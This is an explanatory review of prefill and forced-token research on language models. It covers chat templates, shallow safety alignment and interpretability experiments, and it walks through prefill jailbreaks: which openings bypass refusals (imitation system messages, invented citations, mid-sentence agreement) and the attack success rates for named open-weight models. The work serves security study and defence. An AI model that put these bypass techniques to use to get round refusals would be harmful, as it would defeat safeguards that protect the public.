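# Forced and Prefilled Tokens: What Inserted Text Shows About Recovery and Commitment in Language Models

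## How text is placed in a model's own turn, and what the model can do next

A large language model is a program that continues text. In a chat, that text contains the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the start of its current reply. Someone else can supply the first words of a reply, change a line of the model's reasoning or add a whole earlier message in the model's name, and the model will continue from there. Text inserted at the start of the model's current turn is called a *prefill*. Developers use prefills to fix the format of an answer, and attackers use them to get past refusals (a *prefill attack*). Researchers use them to test whether a model drops words it did not generate, builds on them, argues for them or later denies having meant them.

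### One token at a time

Models take in and produce *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. According to Hugging Face's guide *Text generation*, this repeats until the text reaches a preset length or the model produces a special end token.

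The draw happens outside the network and leaves no trace except the token itself. A token drawn at a probability of 2% enters the network's next run in the same form as one drawn at 90% or one typed by a person. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this. Each step can use the whole text so far, but anything private to a step, including its random choices, reaches the next step only through an explicit extra state. The paper shows why that state matters with an example from earlier work. An ordinary program can easily print a large number followed by its prime factors. It picks the primes, keeps them in memory, prints their product, then prints the primes. A generator with no private memory has to work out the factors from the printed product, which is a hard problem.

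Chat software stores intermediate results in the KV cache. The tutorial *autoregressive text generation* explains that this saves the network from repeating work on tokens it has already processed. The cache does not record who wrote those tokens. A forum post, *notes on transformer consciousness*, is speculative about its main subject, but it explains clearly that feeding a finished text back into the network produces the same activations (the numbers inside the network) as when the model was generating that text.

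The model can still infer which words it wrote and which were inserted. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the model has to estimate how likely it was to produce each word to do this. It could compute the estimate afresh from the earlier text, or use the prediction the network had already formed at the position just before the word. Either estimate can mislead, because a model sometimes samples an unlikely word and a careful editor can insert a likely one.

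Generation after a prefill follows the ordinary rule with a different starting point. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

p(next token | request, forced prefix) = p(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The upright bar means "given". The request is x, and ŷ₁ to ŷₖ are the k tokens that someone has fixed at the start of the reply, with hats to mark them as imposed. The first token that the model supplies is yₖ₊₁. In ordinary generation, the model would have produced the first k tokens too, each from its own distribution. A *forced token* is a single token that an experimenter fixes where the model would otherwise have chosen one.

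### How the software marks a turn

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, even though the chat window shows separate messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a template converts the list of messages into this sequence and adds control tokens to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens an assistant turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

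Prefilling needs only a small change to this routine. The software removes the token that would end the last assistant message, so the model can continue it. In Hugging Face's example, the user asks for an answer in JSON, a data format, and the developer starts the reply with `{"name": "`, which the model then completes. One of the company's tools does this by default when a conversation ends with an assistant message.

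Models learn to treat text differently depending on the markers that label it. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), a model is meant to respond to user text, which is external, to use text from tools as information without obeying it, and to trust and continue assistant text, which is its own output. Because a prefill is marked as assistant text, the model treats it as its own words.

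### Where the text can go

The simplest place to insert text is the start of the model's answer. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly the first 25 words of an answer and stopped mid-sentence, so that the model had to finish the sentence. They deliberately used harmless questions, such as one asking the model to choose between indie and blockbuster games. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings, and then inserted text that argued for the other side.

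They also inserted text into the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A *reasoning model* is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought first. Text inserted there leaves the model room to reconsider before it commits to an answer. In Hugging Face's software, prefilling the answer closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so a reasoning model has no chance to reason about the inserted text before continuing it. Some commercial models do not accept text in the reasoning field. For those, Wang and colleagues opened an imitation reasoning block inside the visible answer, which the model may process differently from a real one.

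Text can also be inserted as an earlier assistant turn. Wang and colleagues wrote a complete assistant message that favored blockbusters, then added a user message asking for one final answer. This is a *past-turn insertion* rather than a prefill, because the inserted message is complete and the model begins a new one.

Inserted text can be as short as a single answer token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer that the model must then explain. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, then replaced its reply with a random word such as "bread". Inserted text can also be as long as a summary of earlier work. When the record of a long-running software agent outgrows the amount of text the model can take in, the software may replace the older part with a summary. Anyone who can edit that summary can change the model's only account of its earlier work.

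### A wrong step in a sum

Suppose a user asks how many pencils there are in 6 boxes of 17 plus 5 loose ones. The right answer is 107. Someone inserts the line "6 × 17 = 92" into the model's turn and lets the model continue.

| Outcome | What the model writes next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | "Wait, 6 × 17 is 102. Adding 5 gives 107." | 107 |
| Continuation | "Adding 5 gives 97." | 97 |
| Rationalisation | "That is 6 × 10 = 60 plus 6 × 7 = 32. Adding 5 gives 97." | 97 |
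| Bypass | "There are 107 pencils." | 107 |

In *recovery*, the model leaves the inserted course and returns to what it would have done without it. In continuation, it follows that course, which shows *commitment*, the influence of words already in the turn on what comes next. In *rationalisation*, it also offers reasons that did not produce the conclusion, such as giving six times seven as 32 instead of 42 to reach 92. In *bypass*, the model neither corrects the wrong line nor uses it. Scoring only the final answer does not distinguish recovery from bypass, but after a bypass the written steps do not lead to the answer.

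Real cases do not always fit neatly into recovery or bypass. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models word problems with partial solutions that contained an arithmetic error. Google's Gemini 3 Flash called the wrong figure a typo, recomputed $7 less than $40 as $33 and reached the right answer. Another model said it would check the partial solution for mistakes and changed its approach, but never identified the error, so its response falls somewhere between recovery and bypass. Other models continued despite the contradiction.

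*Disavowal* can follow any of these outcomes. When asked later about the 92, the model answers that the line was not its own or was not intended. The models Lindsey tested typically called the random word an accident when he asked about it in the next turn. Such an answer is weak evidence by itself, because the wrong sum alone may prompt an apology. Wang and colleagues therefore score a return to the model's usual answer separately from *prefill awareness*, the ability to tell inserted assistant text from its own.

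### The two cases in a hundred

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98 times in 100 when given a certain harmful request, and opens by agreeing the other 2 times. Forcing an agreeing opening puts the model in the rarer case every time. How it continues depends on its training, and there are reasons to expect that the training included few examples of responses that begin this way.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the request together with the reply so far as a *state*, and the next token as an action taken in that state. They sort training methods by the source of the text. In on-policy training, the model generates replies and learns from feedback on them, so it improves in the states it visits. If developers sample 10,000 replies from the invented model, only 200 open by agreeing. Feedback on those 200 may well teach the model to open that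 way less often. Once the rate has fallen to 1 in 1,000, the next 10,000 replies contain ten examples. So as the model gets better at opening with a refusal, it gets less practice at turning back after a bad start. If it never turns back, on-policy training can't reinforce turning back, since such training can only reinforce behaviour that the model already generates, as *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) notes.

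Off-policy training uses text from elsewhere, such as refusals written by people or other models. In principle, such a collection could include replies that begin badly and then recover. A collection of ordinary refusals does not, and it may also teach the model less about the later parts of a refusal than its length suggests. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain why in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Under the standard training loss, the push on the score of the correct next token equals 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.98 for a refusal's first word if p = 0.02, but only 0.02 for a later word that the model finds nearly certain once the refusal is under way (p = 0.98). Training therefore changes the opening a great deal and leaves much of the rest to the model's existing tendency to continue what it has begun.

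Their proof assumes that later tokens become almost certain, but their measurements show a milder effect. On 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, two Llama models without safety training gave sharply higher probabilities to the next token after the first few positions in both kinds of response. As Lyu and colleagues note, a probability of about 0.5 is already high for one exact word in open-ended prose, but it still leaves a training signal of 0.5. The measurements therefore support a signal that weakens at later positions but doesn't vanish. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds that signals are strong early in the response and decay later.

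A test with a forced opening measures what a model does after that opening, but ordinary behaviour also depends on how often the model opens that way, so the invented model may still behave well in ordinary use. Suppose it completes the harmful answer 90% of the time after opening by agreeing, and never after opening with a refusal. Because it opens by agreeing only 2% of the time, its ordinary failure rate is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%, compared with 90% when the opening is forced. Suppose a second model opens by agreeing 30% of the time but then completes the answer in only 10% of those cases. It fails 3% of the time in ordinary use and 10% of the time under the forced opening. The second model is therefore less safe for ordinary users but safer when an attacker can write in the model's turn.

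This separation makes prefilling useful to researchers. Collecting 100 replies that begin with agreement would take about 5,000 ordinary samples from the first model, but only 100 runs with a prefill. A prefill also lets the researcher keep the request fixed while changing a single sentence.

### Choosing the words and counting the results

How much a forced run shows about the model's own conduct depends on whether the model could have written the inserted text itself. If the model sometimes writes that opening after the same request, even rarely, the forced run exactly matches those natural cases, because the network receives the same tokens. If the model would never have written it, the run starts from a state that would not occur naturally. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) calls an insertion *on-policy* when the model could plausibly have produced the text at that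 point, and *off-policy* when it could not. Sentences written by the researcher or taken from another model are usually off-policy. Even a sentence by the same model can be off-policy if it comes from a different context.

In their experiments on chains of thought, models often ignored off-policy sentences or quickly overwrote them. A researcher who sees no effect may then conclude that the reasoning doesn't influence the answer, when the model has only discarded a sentence that did not fit. The pencil sum has this weakness, because a competent model would hardly ever write "6 × 17 = 92", and its recovery from that line may show little about how it handles its own slips. A carrying error such as 112 might be a fairer test. Off-policy text can still suit studies of attacks, because an attacker doesn't need to insert text the model would be likely to write.

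To obtain on-policy text, Macar and colleagues cut the reasoning at the chosen point, had the model write many candidate sentences, and kept those with the meaning they wanted. Researchers can also measure effects this way. In *resampling*, they generate many continuations from one point in a text and count how they end, since a single continuation is one random draw. Macar and colleagues generated 100 for each sentence they studied in a set of blackmail scenarios. With 100 continuations, the estimated rate of an outcome that occurs half the time has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Rare outcomes can be missed entirely, and one with a true rate of 2% fails to appear in about 13% of such batches.

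## Attack studies: how forced openings affect refusal

Most of the evidence on forced openings comes from security researchers, who measure prefill attacks by their *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The rate depends on who judges the answers and how many tries the attacker gets, and studies differ widely on both.

### Early attacks

The first of these attacks used models that anyone could download. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, tested two early families of chat models, Llama-2 and Vicuna, on 485 harmful requests. One version of the attack opened the reply with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. Another added a few words of the answer and stopped mid-sentence, where the researchers expected refusal to be harder. For the smaller Llama-2 model, one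 of the researchers read the answers and judged 0.4% harmful without an attack, 35% after the shorter opening and 91% after the longer one. For Vicuna, an automatic judge rated about 85% of the answers harmful after either opening.

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, applied prefilling to Anthropic's Claude models, which run on the company's servers but accepted prefills at the time. The attack succeeded on all 50 requests with every model they tried, from Claude 2.0 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They combined the prefill with a long prompt designed to prevent refusals, and they allowed up to 10 tries per request on Claude 2.0 and 100 on Claude 2.1. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, used a fixed opening without that prompt. They measured 12% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4% on Claude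 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 91% on OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The extra prompt and the repeated tries probably explain much of the gap between 12% and 100%, though the two studies also used different requests and judges.

### Alignment a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that these attacks work because safety training mostly changes how a model begins its reply. In their account, the training makes refusal openings very likely but leaves later predictions close to those of the *base model*, the version trained only to continue text. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

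Refusals tend to begin alike. On 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. Qi and colleagues then started base models' replies with openings like these. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests on its own, but to only 2% when its reply began "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's Gemma 7B, the rate fell from 85% to 1%. A model with no safety training will therefore usually continue a refusal that someone else has begun. Because of this commitment, training that teaches only the opening can look sufficient in ordinary tests.

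To find out where training had changed the models, the researchers took a harmful answer to each request and compared the predictions of the safety-trained model and its base model at every position. They measured the difference with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

Dₖ = Σᵥ pₖ(v) · log( pₖ(v) / qₖ(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, the safety-trained model assigns v the probability pₖ(v) at position k, and the base model assigns it qₖ(v). If the two distributions are identical, the divergence is zero. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the trained model gives the refusal token a probability of 98% while the base model gives it 2%. The divergence is then about 3.7, using natural logarithms. If the two probabilities are 55% and 50%, it is about 0.005.

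For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower after that. Once part of a harmful answer had been inserted, the safety-trained model predicted the rest much as its base model did. As the researchers forced more tokens of the harmful answers, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%. The weakening training signal that Lyu and colleagues describe would produce this pattern. Their proof also covers repeated rounds of training, because a late position that hardly changes in one round still gives a weak signal in the next.

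Safety training of this kind is also easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and the success rate of attacks on the model rose from 1.5% to 88% after six updates. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

Divergence at later positions is low but not zero, and it varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a standard method made unsafe text less likely even between the 20th and 100th tokens, and that a staged version of the same training had 2.7 times the effect there. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains a model to assess a request before answering, found changes spread across the whole assessment, but the paper still treats shallowness as an established property of current models in general.

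### A test with 115 tries per request

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published a much larger test, covering 50 open-weight models from six developers. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Whoever runs the model can write the start of any reply and switch off any outside filter, so protection depends mostly on the model's own training.

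Their main test used ClearHarm, a set of 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared five variants of each of 23 kinds of prefill, giving 115 tries per request and 20,585 answers per model. Some prefills were just statements agreeing to help. Others were the start of a set of instructions, a citation of an invented source, an imitation system message or text with scrambled spelling.

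Two models judged each answer without access to the prefill. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated from 0 to 5 how much the answer would help someone carry out the request, and Qwen3Guard classified whether it was harmful. An attempt counted as successful only if the answer scored at least 4 and was classified as harmful. To control for the number of attempts, the researchers then sent each request another 115 times with no prefill.

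They report two success rates. Let S(r, a) be 1 if at least one of the five variants of prefill kind a succeeds on request r, and 0 otherwise. Then:

best-strategy rate = maxₐ [ (1/179) Σᵣ S(r, a) ]

any-strategy rate = (1/179) Σᵣ [ maxₐ S(r, a) ]

The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the single most effective kind of prefill works. The any-strategy rate counts a request if any kind of prefill works on it, so it can never be lower. If one kind works on requests 1 to 6 out of 10 and another works on requests 5 to 10, the best-strategy rate is 60% and the any-strategy rate is 100%. Even the best-strategy rate favors the attacker, because it assumes five tries per request and advance knowledge of which kind works best on that model. For the comparison without prefills, the researchers split the 115 answers into 23 groups of five and treated each group as a kind of prefill.

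### Results by model

The table gives ClearHarm success rates for large models from each developer. The five-try columns use the best-strategy rate, and the 115-try columns use the any-strategy rate.

| Model (developer) | No prefill, 5 tries | No prefill, 115 tries | Prefill, 5 tries | Prefill, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B (DeepSeek) | 54% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 44% | 81% | 88% | 97% |
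| Llama 3.1 Instruct 405B (Meta) | 23% | 67% | 91% | 97% |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 16% | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking (Moonshot AI) | 8% | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct (Alibaba) | 6% | 7% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking (Alibaba) | 1% | 1% | 32% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in the reasoning (OpenAI) | 1% | 1% | 17% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped (OpenAI) | 15% | 30% | 91% | 100% |

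With all 115 prefills available, most of these models gave a harmful answer to almost every request, but the effect of prefilling varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 answered 83% of the requests without it, so a determined user hardly needed the attack. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, prefilling raised the share of requests answered from 9% to 100%.

The kind of prefill mattered too. Averaged over six large models, imitation system messages succeeded on 74% of requests, while invented citations and openings that announced instructions each succeeded on about 67%. A general offer to help succeeded on 20%, and an offer that named the request on 47%. Only words spelled backwards and claims that the request had an innocent purpose did worse than the general offer. A developer who tested a model only with a general offer would therefore miss most of its vulnerability to prefills.

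Meta's Llama 3 chat models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the largest was no safer than the smallest under prefill attack, with an any-strategy rate of 97% for both. Without prefills, the largest did better, at 67% against 89% for the smallest. Scale seems to have made bad openings rarer in this family without making the models any better at recovering from one.

Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but the best-strategy rate is lower and shows no steady benefit from model size either. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family it was 82% at 0.6 billion parameters, 55% at 14 billion and 82% at 32 billion. In the later Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the any-strategy rate rose with size, from 70% to 84%. Small models may write less useful instructions, which would lower attack success rates even if safety training had no effect.

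### When the model reasons first

Two reasoning models resisted better than the rest. Struppek and colleagues put most of their prefills at the start of the reasoning. The DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models typically wrote the harmful material in their reasoning, then often refused in the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B usually wrote that the request was not allowed and refused it, which kept its any-strategy rate to 25%.

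That resistance depended on the reasoning. When the researchers skipped it and prefilled the answer, the attack success rate for GPT-OSS-120B rose to 100%. Skipping the reasoning without a prefill raised the rate from 1% to 30%, so the lost chance to reconsider accounts for part of the increase. Prefills tailored to a particular model also worked better than general ones. They reached 92% on GPT-OSS-120B with its reasoning left in, and 55% on Qwen3-Next Thinking, compared with 32% for the best general kind on that model.

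Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026), in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, tested prefills in the reasoning and the answer separately on three hosted models. They planted a complete plan for answering each harmful request in the model's reasoning, or in an imitation of it. The plan had almost no effect by itself but a large one when they also began the answer. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, a stock opening succeeded on 19% of requests alone and on 65% with the planted reasoning. They suggest that the model can still start with a refusal after a finished block of reasoning, but has few natural ways to continue half a sentence of agreement except by complying. Vega and colleagues had stopped their openings mid-sentence for much the same reason. Struppek and colleagues' prefills worked without any opening in the answer, but they left the reasoning unfinished, and the judges counted harmful text in the rest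 of the reasoning.

A forced opening might also make a model less competent, which would make its harmful answers less dangerous. To test this, Struppek and colleagues prefilled replies to harmless questions from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With reasoning skipped, almost every kind of prefill lowered GPT-OSS-120B's MATH-500 score, which started at 96%, by 10 to 54 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, its score fell by an average of about 15 points, from 70%.

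The two Qwen3-Next models kept their reasoning, and their scores fell little or not at all with most kinds of prefill, so the missing reasoning probably caused most of the drop in GPT-OSS's scores. The tailored prefill, which left that reasoning in place, lowered GPT-OSS's score by less than 5 points on either test. An attacker can therefore sometimes get a model to comply without making it much less capable. However, the requests in ClearHarm are mostly for general information, and Struppek and colleagues did not test specialized technical requests, where a loss of reasoning would matter more.

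### What counts as a success

Many of the attacks counted as successful in these studies include a refusal. Vega and colleagues counted an answer as harmful even if the model took it back at the end, because the attacker already had the material. Struppek and colleagues did the same when a model reasoned its way through harmful instructions and then declined to answer. This makes sense in a security test, but it groups models that recover late with models that never recover.

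Brůna and colleagues used a separate category for replies that gave more than one sentence of harmful text before breaking off. With the stock opening, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied fully on 19% of requests and broke off partway on another 22%. In one run it started a tutorial on counterfeit goods, wrote "But wait, this is a terrible idea" and refused to go on.

Failures are also mixed, since a try fails if the model refuses, goes off topic or complies badly. Llama 3.2 1B, a small base model with no training to refuse, was given five tries without a prefill. It produced something that Qwen3Guard classified as harmful on 98% of requests, but an answer that GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated useful enough on only 18%. Vega and colleagues noticed that some of their successes contained only very general or possibly wrong information. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were correct,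 though they expect most to be.

They did compare the level of detail in the prefilled answers with that in answers from modified copies of the same models, whose refusals other developers had removed by editing the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, acting as judge, preferred the prefilled answer in 87% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B, but preferred the modified copy's answer in 86% and 92% of pairs for the two Qwen3-Next models. A Qwen3-Next model that complies after a prefill may therefore still give less detail than it could.

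Automatic judges make mistakes that can change the ranking of models. In Vega and colleagues' study, the success rate on the smaller Llama-2 model was 66% according to the automatic judge, Llama Guard, but 91% according to the human reader. Llama Guard missed about a third of the answers that the reader called harmful, and the researchers suspected that it gave too much weight to phrases such as "I'm sorry".

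A similar problem may have made Qwen3-Next Thinking look more resistant than it is. Its best-strategy rate was 88% according to one judge and 97% according to the other, but the combined rate was 32% because both had to flag the same answer. In one published example, the model gave harmful advice in its reasoning and then refused. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored the reply 4 out of 5, while Qwen3Guard found no harm in it. Struppek and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand and concluded that the errors did not affect the overall trends. However, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) warns that a judge whose error rates differ between models can create large false differences between them, even if its overall accuracy is the same for each.

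The number of tries can change a result just as much. If a model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and each try is independent, an attacker succeeds on about 5% of requests with five tries and 69% with 115. For Llama 3.1 405B without prefills, the measured rate rose from 23% to 67%. *Sockpuppetting* found that using even three easily written prefills instead of one raised success by up to 38%. Neither of Struppek and colleagues' rates measures how often a single prefill works on its first try, which is the figure closest to a model's chance of recovery.

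Success rates also depend on the requests. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), which used a different kind of attack, found substantially higher rates on ClearHarm than on another common set, even though ClearHarm concerns more catastrophic harms. Without prefills, the success rate on DeepSeek-R1 fell from 83% to 22% when Struppek and colleagues used StrongREJECT, a broader set that includes disinformation, hate and ordinary crime. With prefills, the any-strategy rate on StrongREJECT was still 90%.

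### Models outside the tests

Struppek and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their results do not cover the Claude, Gemini and GPT models that companies run on their own servers. Outside researchers can test how those models respond to a forced opening only if the interface accepts a prefill. Li and colleagues had to leave out every OpenAI model after GPT-3.5 Turbo, including GPT-4o. Brůna and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5, but OpenAI's interfaces ignored any reply text they supplied, and some later Claude models rejected it. Outsiders therefore do not know how the models that ignored or rejected prefills would continue from a forced opening.

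When a hosted model does accept a prefill, something other than the model may be keeping the attack success rate low. In Brůna and colleagues' tests, the success rate against Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded 1%, which they take as a sign that providers can fix the weakness at scale. But when Li and colleagues attacked earlier Claude models, they found that replies often stopped after a few words, and suspected that a separate filter had cut the replies off.

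## Internal measurements of forced openings and forced answers

Attack success rates measure how often a forced opening works, but not why it works. The opening might keep the model from detecting that the request is harmful, block a refusal that was about to start, or just make a compliant reply the most likely continuation. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need the activations a model computes at each layer for each token, so they work with open-weight models.

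Researchers mainly use three tools. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the model's activations. In *activation patching*, they insert activations from one run into another, or add a chosen pattern to them, and see how the output changes. In *ablation*, they remove a signal or component to find out what depends on it. A *direction* is a pattern of activations that tracks some property, and researchers can add or remove it.

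### The harm signal at the prompt

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested the prefill "Sure, here is" on four small chat models and studied Qwen2.5-1.5B most closely. That model refused all 100 harmful requests without the prefill and 3 with it. A probe at the last token of the prompt scored requests from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The harmful requests that the model answered with the prefill averaged 0.975, while ordinary harmless requests averaged 0.055.

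The prefill could not have changed those scores, because it comes after the prompt and the model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. For the same reason, a prefill does not affect a monitor that reads only the prompt. As Kwon points out, the design therefore guarantees that the harm signal survives, so its survival is not a discovery. The experiment does show that the signal was strong to begin with, so a failure to detect the harm does not explain why the model complied.

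Attacks that rewrite the request work differently. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) measured separate directions for harm and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the model to play a persona weakened the refusal signal at the prompt but left the harm signal in place. Rewording the request weakened the harm signal, and disguising the request as code weakened both. In all three cases, the model kept writing the harmful answer even though the harm signal rose again as it wrote. The rise was weaker for the code attack.

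The harm signal does influence the outcome when the opening is less committal. Kwon replaced "Sure, here is" with a phrase that only acknowledged the request, and the model then refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one has the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% by chance. Neither the length of the request nor its number of alarming words predicted refusal noticeably better than chance. With only 70 requests this is moderate evidence, but it suggests that the harm signal makes refusal more likely and that a strong prefill outweighs it.

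### Restoring the signal in the reply

If the harm signal at the prompt is too weak to overcome the prefill, strengthening it inside the reply might restore refusals. Kwon added the harm direction to the activations over a 22-token window, consisting of the prefill and the first 18 generated tokens. Adding it over the whole window restored 41% of refusals. Adding it over only the first half restored 42%, while adding it over only the second half restored 6%, even at double strength. These results fit the account of shallow safety alignment. But adding the direction only at the start of the reply restored 9%, which shows that the critical stretch is longer than one token.

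When Kwon added the signal only to generated tokens, and not to the prefill, refusals stayed at or below 3%. The signal therefore has to reach the inserted words, and extending it over the next few tokens strengthens the effect. The prefill's wording also mattered. The same intervention restored 86% of refusals after the single word "Sure," but only 6% to 12% after a longer opening that promised a detailed guide.

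Some of the restored refusals have nothing to do with harm. In a related test, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals and random directions of equal strength restored 14% on average, so disturbing the computation is sometimes enough to make the model refuse again. This effect can make the results of a cruder patch very misleading. When Kwon replaced all the activations at the start of the reply with their average over harmful prompts, refusals returned to 100%, but using the average over harmless prompts had the same effect.

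A patch built from the model's own refusals worked better and passed its control. Kwon averaged the early activations of replies in which the model refused without a prefill, subtracted the average for replies under attack, and added the difference to the activations in new attacked runs. This restored 74% of refusals on 100 requests not used to compute the difference, while a random pattern of the same size restored none. On Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, the figures were 69% and 2%. The refusing state evidently includes more than the harm direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Kwon found no single direction that separated refusals from compliance as well as a probe using all the activations did.

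### Cutting attention to the prefill

Patching shows where a counter-signal works, but not how the prefill keeps its influence as the reply grows. One possible mechanism is *attention*, the part of the network that lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens. Kwon blocked attention from the early generated tokens to the prefill. As a control, Kwon separately blocked attention to other prompt tokens that had received the same total attention. Kwon then repeated both tests on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

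| Attention blocked | Refusals, chat model | Harmful content, chat model | Harmful content, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 51% | 64% |
| Early reply to prefill | 24% | 18% | 25% |
| Early reply to other tokens (control) | 1% | 50% | 64% |
| Late reply to prefill | 4% | 53% | 61% |

The base model is the best evidence against active suppression. It has no trained refusal for the prefill to suppress, yet its harmful output depends on the prefill in much the same way as the chat model's. A base model with 7 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with harmful content falling from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. The simplest explanation is that both kinds of model continue the harmful text because they keep drawing on its opening, as they would with any other text. When they can no longer do so, the chat model sometimes refuses and the base model drifts off topic.

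Blocking attention to the prefill makes compliant next tokens less likely, and safety training does affect where the lost probability goes. In the chat model, about 24% of it went to words that open a refusal, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon could not determine whether the prefill had been suppressing a small tendency to refuse or whether refusal was simply the chat model's next most likely continuation.

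The intervention also left most of the compliance in place. One reason is that the network computes the first generated token from its activations at the last prefill token, before the block can take effect. The experiment therefore tests how the prefill sustains compliance but provides little evidence about how compliance starts.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, give safety training a larger role. They took a phrase that invites an answer and moved it from inside the user's message to just after the marker that ends it, where it acts much like a prefill. They then looked for the *attention heads*, the individual units that compute attention, that most affected the outcome. Disabling some of them, which they called safety heads, raised the attack success rate, while disabling others, which they called continuation heads, lowered it. In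 Llama-2-7B-Chat, amplifying three safety heads fivefold cut the success rate on one set of requests from 16% to 4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64%.

Kwon, by contrast, disabled each of the 336 heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B in turn and never reduced its refusals of plain harmful requests. The two results are compatible, because a model that refuses nearly every plain request can lose one head without any visible change, whereas an attack brings it close enough to the boundary between refusing and complying that a few heads can decide the outcome. The continuation heads may also support fluent text of any kind, which would agree with the base-model result. The two studies disagree about how strongly safety training opposes continuation, which they measured in different models and by different methods.

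Kwon ran the full set of experiments on only two models, with 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and used about 100 requests per condition. The 21-point gap between blocking the prefill and the control has a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 30 points. Kwon also counted refusals by searching for fixed phrases, which can miss a refusal in unusual words or a reply that only pretends to help. In a sample of 50 replies generated under attack by Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48 contained no refusal phrase, and 45 of those were harmful when read manually. The phrase count was less reliable after the harm-direction patch, when many replies counted as compliance were harmless evasions.

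Blocking attention to the prefill may not restore refusals in larger models. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the prefill lowered refusals from 98% to 24%, and blocking attention to it left them at 20%. The blocking still reduced harmful content from 16% to zero, compared with 23% in the control, so this model also depended on the prefill.

### One forced Yes or No

Forced text can also influence a model in later turns. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) inserted a one-word answer into an earlier turn and measured its effect on the model's answer to a different question. The study covered 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Armstrong chose 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes and lawyers, and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each type of subject. The six questions form 30 ordered pairs per subject, or 3,600 in all. In one pair, the conversation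 contains a forced Yes or No to whether chess is a sport, and the model then answers whether chess is physically demanding.

Armstrong defines the *coupling* of two questions as the difference that the forced answer makes to the *log-odds* of the second one:

ℓ = ln( p(Yes) / p(No) )

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No)

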